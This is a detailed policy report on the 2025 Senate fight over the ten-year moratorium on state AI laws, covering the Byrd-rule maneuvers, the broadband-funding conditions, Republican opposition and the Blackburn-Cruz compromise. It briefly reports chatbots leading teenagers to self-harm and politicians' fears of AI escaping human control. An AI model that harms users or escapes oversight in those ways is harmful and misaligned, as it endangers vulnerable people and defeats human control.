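# The Republican revolt against the federal moratorium on state AI laws, June to July 2025

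## What would the moratorium have done, and who wanted it?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate rewrote the clause several times in June, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Allies of President Trump had written and promoted the clause, but other Republicans, including governors, state attorneys general and populist activists, had turned against it.

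The clause, which became known as the moratorium, was meant to preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Congress has preempted state laws many times, usually by replacing them with a national rule. But the House bill would have suspended the state AI laws without setting a national rule in their place. States had passed dozens of these laws, while Congress had passed very few AI laws of its own.

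### The House text

Section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). States could still have passed such laws. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process built on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences a human decision. Read literally, that includes a statistical model that ranks loan applicants.

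The moratorium would still have let states enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and any law whose main purpose was to clear the way for AI, for instance by speeding up permits. It was less clear whether states could enforce generally applicable laws, which cover everyone's conduct and do not single out AI (a consumer fraud statute, say). Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, read the exceptions as sparing any rule that treats AI and comparable software alike, as did the moratorium's supporters. But the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), found no support for that reading in either the committee's text or the one the House passed.

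Weil has a good argument, because the word "and" links the conditions for exemption. To be exempt, a law's main purpose had to be to help AI, and the law also had to impose no special requirement on AI and charge no unequal fee. A fraud statute meets the last two conditions but not the first. A court might have held that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI at all, but nobody could have known that in advance.

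For the laws at risk, the fullest list came from an opponent, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, named among others:

- Colorado's law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination
- California's law requiring developers to disclose what data they trained on
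- Utah's law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI
- Montana's law letting candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes in the 60 days before an election
- the parts of 17 states' privacy laws, including those of Texas and Tennessee, that let people opt out of automated profiling

Cantwell was more tentative about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law protecting a person's voice and likeness from AI imitation, saying only that the moratorium "could" affect it. There was little dispute about the central cases. Zweifel-Keegan, who was not campaigning against the bill, also identified the Colorado law and the profiling rules as targets.

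### From a think-tank post to the House floor

The idea dates to May 2024, when Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. His plan would have barred both the federal government and the states from creating new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes or open-ended liability for algorithms. It also allowed for exceptions in fields that states traditionally run, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The House text kept the limits on states but dropped the federal limits and the exceptions.

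In April 2025, Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which later drafted the moratorium on state AI laws (Thierer, 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). His favourite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from taxing internet access while online commerce became established.

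Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea at a hearing on 8 May (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). He credited the internet boom partly to the 1998 law, which he described as a ten-year moratorium, though Zweifel-Keegan says its first term was three years. He asked the four technology executives whether they would support a "10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of "one federal approach focused on light touch". Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and pre-release reviews. Both men were describing a federal policy, but the moratorium did not contain one.

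Three days later, on 11 May, the House committee released its text (Tech Policy Press, *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative*, 2025), and on 13 May it approved it. Brown and O'Brien wrote in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (2025) that the clause "surprised tech industry watchers and outraged state governments". Zweifel-Keegan concluded from Cruz's question that the two chambers had been coordinating, which seems right since both had chosen ten years.

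Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who became one of the moratorium's main defenders in the House, had earlier wanted something else. In February he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. On 22 May the House passed the bill containing the moratorium by 215 votes to 214, as Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports. The bill also covered taxes, immigration and much else, so the margin is poor evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

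### Why the ban became a condition on broadband money

Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. Reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority, which the Republicans had. Under the Byrd rule, as Weil explains it, every provision in a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other policy aim. A provision with no direct budget effect can still survive if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears both parties and advises on which provisions comply. The majority normally follows that advice, in which case a provision that fails needs 60 votes to stay in.

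The House drafters had placed the moratorium beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI, presumably to argue that a tangle of state laws would get in the way of the purchase. Weil thought this argument hopeless. He pointed to 2021, when the parliamentarian advised that a minimum wage increase was extraneous even though the Congressional Budget Office had found that it would substantially affect the budget. The moratorium had a much weaker link to federal spending than the wage increase did.

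Cruz evidently saw the same problem. On 5 June he released a different text, printed in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). It moved the moratorium into the law behind BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), the $42.45 billion federal programme that pays states to extend broadband. The text added $500 million to the programme, opened it to AI infrastructure, and denied new money to any state that enforced AI laws. It also left out the House's exception for criminal penalties. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Unlike a free-standing ban, a condition on a grant is a term of federal spending.

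On Saturday 21 June, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had cleared the provision, which meant it would not need 60 votes, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). The decision was a general surprise. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide of two decades who was lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete he was "shocked". Late changes to the text seem to have helped. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that a new $25 million set-aside for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure had got the provision through, and Democratic staff pointed to small budget effects that the Congressional Budget Office could now score. The cleared text also replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", though the length was still ten years.

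Cruz published that text on 25 June. A day later, senators said the parliamentarian had reopened her review because it was unclear whether the condition applied to the new $500 million or to all of BEAD, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*. On 27 June she advised that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", as Senate Democrats put it in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. Cruz said "the issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

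### What a state would risk for one dollar

Cruz maintained throughout that only the new money was at stake. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from his staff, called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" because a state that wanted none of the $500 million could ignore it. His office added that the government had already obligated the original $42.45 billion. That was true, but "obligated" means legally committed, not paid. The government had yet to pay out most of the money because the Commerce Department still had to approve each state's final plan.

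But a different paragraph of the bill gave the department a new power to "deobligate", or withdraw, grant funds from a state that broke the moratorium, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The bill did not limit that power to the new funds.

A state that accepted even one dollar of the $500 million could have enforced no AI law until ten years after the bill's enactment, unless an exception applied. If its attorney general sued a landlord under a law against rent-setting algorithms, believing the law was exempt as generally applicable, and the Commerce Department disagreed, the department could have taken back both the dollar and the state's entire BEAD grant. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, an honest mistake about the exceptions would have been no defence. If the department later offered the money again, the moratorium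 would have been a condition of that offer too. Bullock and Arnold thought the landlord's software supplier could probably have gone to court as well, because the text flatly forbade enforcement and courts have let airlines sue over similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act.

The old BEAD fund was about 85 times the size of the new one, so a state stood to lose far more than it could gain. The risk also varied by state. Obsolete calculated that BEAD money equalled 22 per cent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 per cent of New York's.

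Before 27 June, a state that refused the new money might still have put its existing broadband funds at risk. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found that the 25 June text required every BEAD state to certify compliance in its regular reports and applied the condition to "expenditures", the stage at which states draw down money already promised to them. That same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". This did not help Cruz, because a voluntary scheme would create a single standard only if every state joined.

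The rewrite that followed the 27 June ruling fixed nearly all of this for states that declined the extra money, as the Center for American Progress acknowledged, but not for states that accepted it. On 30 June Cruz's office still maintained that a state could lose existing BEAD funds only if it took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cruz was right that a state could decline, but his office's position concedes the critics' main point, that accepting put existing funds at risk. Cantwell went further and argued that, under the five-year version then under consideration, Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until it took the new money. Cruz's office said that was wrong.

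### The case for it, and its backers

A large AI model is much the same product in every state. If each state writes its own rules, a developer must either comply with all of them or follow the strictest everywhere, in which case one state's legislators govern people who never elected them. Preventing this is a large part of why the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, counted more than 1,000 AI measures pending nationwide. A five-person start-up, unlike Google, cannot afford the lawyers needed to comply with so many different laws. Supporters argued that states would keep their ordinary laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy under the moratorium.

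Cruz also cited competition with China. His committee's summary warned that the United States was at risk of "ceding its dominance" unless Congress acted soon, and at the May hearing he used Europe as an example of how regulation harms a technology industry. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued that state legislation lets federal lawmakers claim the system is working and avoid hard decisions, so blocking state laws would push Congress to write a proper law.

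Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium to name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, replied that state bills contained 57 different definitions of AI, which shows inconsistency but not contradiction. Obsolete's criticism of the word "conflicting" is therefore fair, but it doesn't answer the supporters' argument about cost, because having to follow the strictest state's law everywhere is what they complained of.

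The missing federal standard is harder to defend. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". AEI hoped Congress would fill the gap, but Congress might have failed to act for the full ten years. The 27 June ruling also weakened the argument that the moratorium would prevent a patchwork of state laws. The new fund came to less than $9 million each if split evenly among the 56 states and territories in BEAD. California could easily turn that down and keep enforcing its laws, so the patchwork would remain.

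But the moratorium had powerful supporters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, along with Lutnick and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios. Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Industry supporters included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. Free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth also endorsed it.

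It is less certain who pushed hardest. An unnamed technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. This is only one person's account, but it fits with companies' filings to the White House earlier in the year, in which Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI all asked the federal government to preempt state laws and Microsoft did not mention preemption.

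None of these backers had a vote in the Senate. Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the provision, only four Republicans would need to join them.

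## Who on the right opposed it, and for what reasons?

Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican senator known for attacking large technology companies, offered one of those four votes in May. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he said in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. He thought people needed more rights over their personal data and artists needed more rights over their songs and writing, and that the moratorium would stop states from protecting either. *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom 'Big, Beautiful Bill'?* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that Hawley also thought each state should be free to try its own rules.

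When Cruz turned the ban into a condition on broadband money, Hawley's office said he would try to strip the new version too, according to Roll Call. He was drafting an amendment with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. They planned to offer it during the vote-a-rama, the session in which senators vote on one amendment after another to a budget bill.

In Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025), Rand Paul of Kentucky said he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do", whatever the issue. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the Republican lawmakers against it were either uneasy about special treatment for Big Tech or worried about states' rights; Hawley had both concerns. A strict federal AI law might satisfy someone who distrusts Big Tech, but not someone who thinks Washington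 should leave the subject to the states.

On 25 June Hawley, Paul and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's musicians, wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, asking him to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Rick Scott of Florida and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had voiced concerns but had not promised to vote against it. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had said "Let the states experiment", which the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025) included in its collection of conservative objections. But he told Bloomberg Government only that ten years "might be a little long", an objection that a shorter moratorium would meet. Most of the Republican senators NOTUS spoke to in May liked the policy's aims, even if they had not read the text.

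### Greene's reversal

On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a congresswoman from Georgia and one of Trump's most loyal supporters, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. In a post that Fox News printed, she wrote that she would have voted no had she known, and that she would vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the clause still there. Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill. Greene answered that none of them had mentioned the clause before she did. Forty attorneys general had warned Congress about it in writing six days before the House voted.

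Greene mainly argued for states' rights. She wrote that Republicans are supposed to reduce federal power, and that this clause took power away from the states. She also argued that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, so it was dangerous to restrict the states for that long. That uncertainty is a reason for some government to keep the power to act, but not necessarily a state government. Greene's answer was that no federal law was being offered.

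She also raised a local worry at a House hearing on 5 June. Her manufacturing district had an unemployment rate of 2.8 per cent, and she feared AI could give it one of the highest rates in the country, according to FOX 13's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. MeriTalk reports that she also told the hearing she supported many uses of AI. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, defended the clause there, arguing that states could still debate and pass AI laws and would only have to pause enforcement.

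The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected Greene's demand on 4 June. He said "deep blue states" might stifle AI with regulation and leave the country weaker against China, and added that some of the analysis behind the clause was classified. He denied that the clause took away states' rights, arguing that states could still pass criminal laws and generally applicable ones. He thought Congress itself should regulate AI. Greene was unimpressed, telling Caldwell, "I haven't read that bill yet" (*Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025).

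Cruz's text, released the next day, undercut Johnson's reassurance by dropping the exception for criminal penalties. Lawyers already disagreed about whether the House text spared generally applicable laws. But Greene did not really answer Johnson's point about blue states. She said that most governors want AI jobs and would pass few rules, and that the others had a right to regulate. Even if most states passed few rules, a company that sells the same model everywhere would still have to follow California's.

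The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so on the same turnout Greene's switch alone would have defeated it. Republicans held eight more seats than Democrats, Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* for The Verge, so with every member voting, it would have taken four Republican defections to defeat the bill on a tie. Van Beek, the former Senate aide lobbying against the moratorium, expected Greene to face "unbelievable pressure" if she were the last obstacle to Trump's main bill.

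Few House members would probably have stood with her. Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025) reports that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, had written a letter in June asking for the provision to be removed. But when Caldwell asked its chairman, Andy Harris of Maryland, on 26 June whether the issue was high on his radar, he said "Not at all" and added that it would not be a deal-breaker for anyone. Eric Burlison of Missouri said it was not a deal-breaker for him and that he could see both sides. Michael Cloud of Texas was busy with spending cuts. Chip Roy of Texas was more critical, saying that states use AI rules to protect their constituents, but he did not threaten to vote against the bill over the provision.

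### "AI amnesty"

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, objected mostly to the people in charge of AI. "I'm against a completely unregulated AI driven by four people," he told Nguyen after the Senate vote. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and David Sacks, and later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Bannon's list of enemies is strange for someone fighting the moratorium. It includes Amodei, who had publicly opposed the moratorium, and Musk, who had supported a California AI safety bill the year before, but not Marc Andreessen, one of the moratorium's most prominent backers. Bannon seems to have cared more about how few people control the technology than about who wrote the clause. He also had a feud with Musk, and Salon (2025) suggested that AI might be part of it. Another reason for his opposition was jobs. In May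 he warned his listeners of "mass unemployment", particularly among people under 30 in entry-level work, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025).

Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the conservative advocacy group Article III Project, called the moratorium "AI amnesty". He argued that for ten years it would let technology companies censor conservatives, take creators' work and harm children without answering to the states.

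The censorship argument concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limit how social media companies remove users and posts. Many conservatives believe the companies silenced them during the pandemic and around elections. Davis told Bannon's audience that the moratorium would let companies ignore those laws. This was a reasonable reading of the House text, whose definition of an automated decision system could cover software that ranks or removes posts. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, likewise wrote in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025) that the definition might cover TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's recommendations. At least 12 states require parental consent or age checks before minors can use such platforms, and he thought the moratorium could block those laws because they single out social media.

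Davis's copyright argument was weaker. He argued that training AI on other people's work without paying is infringement, and that competition with China doesn't excuse it. RedState (2025), a conservative news site, quotes him as saying "we don't have to steal content to compete with China". He may be right about infringement, but copyright is federal law and the moratorium applied only to state and local law, so an author could still have sued an AI company for infringement if the moratorium had passed. Creators stood to lose related state protections, such as California's rule that developers disclose their training data and possibly Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

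Heritage shared some of Davis's worries and added others. Cochrane cited reports of chatbots leading teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and Amodei's estimate that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 per cent within five years. Cochrane argued that states should experiment because nobody yet knows which rules work. His colleague Wesley Hodges told Caldwell that the broadband condition would mainly affect rural Republican states, which needed the money most.

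But Cochrane was open to some preemption. He accepted that California and Colorado were imposing harmful "European-style" rules, and he wanted Congress to consider narrow limits on state laws like theirs. Heritage therefore agreed with the moratorium's supporters on much of the problem. "I think everyone in the conservative movement agrees we need to beat China," Cochrane said in AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Vice President J.D. Vance was similarly torn. He did not want California's rules to govern AI, but he wanted to protect country musicians in Nashville, and he said he could "go both ways".

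Republican voters seem to have leaned towards the critics. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. The result deserves some caution because Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the same institute had argued in print that technology should never advance at the family's expense. But Salon cites a Pew survey with a similar result, in which 56 per cent of Republicans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough.

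### Governors, attorneys general and legislators

The attorneys general had objected before any of the national campaigners. Their letter of 16 May had 40 signatories, 37 from states and one each from the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. Some reports give the number as 37 because they count only the states. Fifteen of the state signatories were Republicans, including those of Ohio, Virginia, Louisiana and Utah.

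Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, one of the two Republicans among the letter's four leaders, said the states and the federal government together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech" in *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025). He argued that AI would amplify all those risks and add new ones, so this was a bad time to remove half of the enforcers. At a briefing in June he said the moratorium would leave people for ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*. He also said he wanted America to dominate AI. Because attorneys general enforce these laws, Skrmetti was defending his own office as well as consumers, but he also knew better than most how often companies break them.

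State legislators followed on 3 June with a letter signed by 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. They said the ban would stop them from protecting residents against deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses, StateScoop reports. Later that month eight Republican legislators held a press conference, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Brandon Guffey of South Carolina warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after heavy use of an AI companion. He said that if Congress passed the moratorium, he would pass AI rules just to challenge it in court.

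Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo the AI protections for children that the Texas legislature had just passed. The legislature meets every two years and had finished its session. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that "it's two years before we'll be back". She wrote to both of Texas's U.S. senators, including Cruz, asking them to remove the moratorium.

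Republican governors were the last to object. On 27 June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led 17 of them in a letter to Thune and Johnson. The Republican governors (2025) defended particular laws, including Utah's disclosure law. Arkansas had set basic copyright guidelines for generative AI, protected people from unauthorised use of their likeness, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. These measures are modest, and it is hard to see how any of them would slow American companies in competition with China. The governors also pointed out that states had already banned companies tied to the Chinese government from buying farmland.

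They overstated the threat. They wrote that the provision would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way", but by then it was a condition on broadband money, with exceptions. The parliamentarian had already asked Cruz's committee to limit the condition to the new $500 million. A governor could have protected all of these laws by turning down the new money.

But the letter made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium. The governors called the rest of the bill "a win for the American people" and asked only for the removal of "one small portion". A senator could therefore vote to strike the moratorium and still claim to support Trump's bill. Of the Senate's 53 Republicans, 32 represented states whose governors had signed. The governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Thune and Johnson, both signed. Ron DeSantis of Florida did not,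 but he had separately criticised the moratorium and pointed to child-safety rules he had signed into law.

### Did fear of catastrophe move them?

Some of the groups fighting the moratorium worry mainly about catastrophic risk, such as advanced AI escaping human control or helping someone kill a very large number of people. Van Beek worked for one of them, the Future of Life Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit concerned with both present harms and emerging risks from AI, coordinated the state legislators' letter and hosted the Republicans' press conference. But *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an account of the vote in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes the result as a win for critics of the technology industry more than for AI safety.

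That fits what most of these Republicans said. Hawley talked about personal data and songs, Paul about federal power, and the governors about deepfakes and disclosure. Skrmetti mentioned "new risks we don't fully understand", but the harms he named were violations of privacy, consumer and antitrust law. Cochrane is the clearest case, because he opposed the moratorium but still wanted Congress to stop a few states from imposing what he called "doomer AI standards" on everyone else. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe, so he would have let Congress preempt laws written out of that fear.

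Greene and Bannon, by contrast, warned about losing control of AI. Greene made this part of her public case against the clause in the same week as her reversal. She told Caldwell that AI's own creators "don't know if AI will kill us all", and she wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films. In May Bannon said AI had to be "reviewed, thought through, until this thing spins out of control". By mid-June he was calling it the most radical transformation in human history, with "the most irresponsible people" in charge.

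Some of this fear was religious. Bannon accused AI's builders of seeking eternal life and rejecting the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could attempt. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May took a milder view. They wanted AI to accelerate, but responsibly.

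Bannon's later conduct suggests he meant it. In October 2025 he signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have AI models vetted before release. He was already saying much the same before the vote, though he could have grown more worried after it.

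Neither Greene nor Bannon had a vote in the Senate. Transformer argued that a moratorium limited to laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, a California bill that Musk backed and the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic harm. Transformer's prediction seems sound. Paul would presumably still have voted no, since he did not care what the state laws were about, and Hawley, who wanted some oversight of AI, might have joined him, but it is hard to name two more Republican senators who would have.

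## What did the Blackburn–Cruz compromise offer, and would it have protected the laws it named?

Unlike Rand Paul, Marsha Blackburn was willing to let Congress override state AI laws if it first passed its own protections. According to Tech Policy Press, she said at a Senate hearing on deepfakes in May that "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress passed something "federally preemptive".

She made the same case on 18 June at a press conference with Cantwell (transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). She argued that Tennessee's singers and songwriters earn their living from their names and voices, and that in ten years without state enforcement someone could use these to build "an entire virtual you". She wanted a national standard and had bills ready, including the NO FAKES Act, which she described as very similar to Tennessee's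 ELVIS Act. Another was the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make technology companies take steps against harmful material such as posts about eating disorders (Gross, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*, 2025). Thune, the majority leader, was one of that bill's sponsors, but Congress had passed neither bill.

In the last week of June, Blackburn privately offered Cruz a two-year moratorium. Axios (2025) saw the offer, which would exempt existing state AI laws, along with rules on children's online safety and on civil torts, the wrongs for which people can sue.

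Cruz responded publicly to Blackburn's concern on 26 June, saying his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act" (Privacy Daily, *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Fellow Republican Lindsey Graham of South Carolina hoped the two could find a resolution, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, also a Republican, said she would probably side with Cruz if he was right about laws like Tennessee's. His assurance was doubtful. One exemption in his text covered laws that imposed no "civil liability" on AI systems, but the ELVIS Act makes suppliers of voice-cloning software liable in civil court. Cruz would have had to rely on the exemption for generally applicable laws.

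On 27 June Blackburn's office said her attempts to work with Cruz had been "to no avail" and that she would offer an amendment to strike the whole provision, according to Axios. On 29 June she announced a deal. Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", she said in a statement quoted in The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The moratorium would now last five years. The deal included no federal protection for children or artists. Blackburn said only that she looked forward to working with Cruz on the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law in the coming months.

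### The new exemption

Blackburn submitted the new text as amendment 2602 the same day, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). The amendment added examples to the exemption for generally applicable laws: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their identity), and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It then listed "a body of common law", meaning law built up through judges' decisions, such as the law of negligence.

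A condition at the end of the clause limited it to law "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose of the law or regulation". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a press release from Cantwell, gives this wording.

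The examples added in the compromise did not protect Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination or California's on training data, because both regulate AI directly. The deal addressed Blackburn's complaints but not those of the Republican governors, who had defended Utah's disclosure law two days earlier. Cantwell thought the moratorium would still block that law too.

The burden condition had a sensible purpose. Without some limit, a state could pass a broad AI statute, call it consumer protection and keep enforcing it. According to CFO Dive, Cruz said the compromise let states protect consumers and creators "without giving the Left a backdoor to push their woke social agenda". But a test strict enough to catch a disguised AI statute might also catch the laws Blackburn was trying to save.

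### The ELVIS Act under the burden test

The ELVIS Act never mentions AI. Its text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), lets people sue three groups:

- advertisers and fundraisers who knowingly use someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent
- anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorised it
- anyone who supplies an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorised it

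The moratorium would have bound Tennessee only if the state had taken the new broadband money. Even then, the new exemption might have protected the Act, which falls into one of the listed categories because it protects a person's voice. If the burden condition applied only to common law, the last item before it, the Act would probably have been safe. If the condition applied to the whole list, the Act would have had to meet it too.

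Bullock and Arnold, writing on the night of the deal, thought the condition applied to the whole list. They pointed to the comma that separates the condition from the items before it. They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so it would be odd to apply the condition to common law alone.

The comma is weak evidence for the argument, and Cantwell's press release prints the clause without it. The closing words are better evidence, because the burden had to serve the purpose "of the law or regulation", and the clause uses "law or regulation" for statutes and rules, as distinct from "a body of common law". A condition meant only for common law is unlikely to refer to the purpose of a statute.

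The R Street Institute, Thierer's think tank, defended the text in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It did not really dispute that the condition covered the whole list, but argued that generally applicable laws had been exempt all along and that the amendment simply named a few of them. It dismissed warnings of big loopholes as a scare and expected the opposite problem, that states would "contort" the exemption to regulate AI under other names. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the change made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

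But R Street did not explain what the burden condition would do. It listed common-law remedies and consumer protection among the laws already exempt. If they were, making them pass a new test narrowed the exemption. The AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the ten-year version for this reason. Bullock and Arnold likewise thought that data protection and facial recognition laws might lose their earlier exemption, and the amendment's wording supports their reading and the AFL-CIO's over R Street's.

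They were less convincing on the ELVIS Act itself, writing that laws like it "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", so the Act would probably fail the test. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) called a disproportionate impact on AI "certain". That is too sweeping, because someone who knowingly releases an unauthorized imitation of a singer may be liable whether a person or a computer did the singing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wondered whether the Act could apply to cover bands and celebrity impersonators. A court would probably still have let a singer sue the person who posted the fake song.

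The rule for toolmakers was in much more danger. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as "squarely targeted" at those responsible for AI models and platforms that let users create such audio. Tennessee's governor had promoted the Act as protection against "the misuse of artificial intelligence", and a company's lawyers would surely have quoted that phrase. The toolmaker rule also lets a singer sue the source of the fakes instead of each person who posts one.

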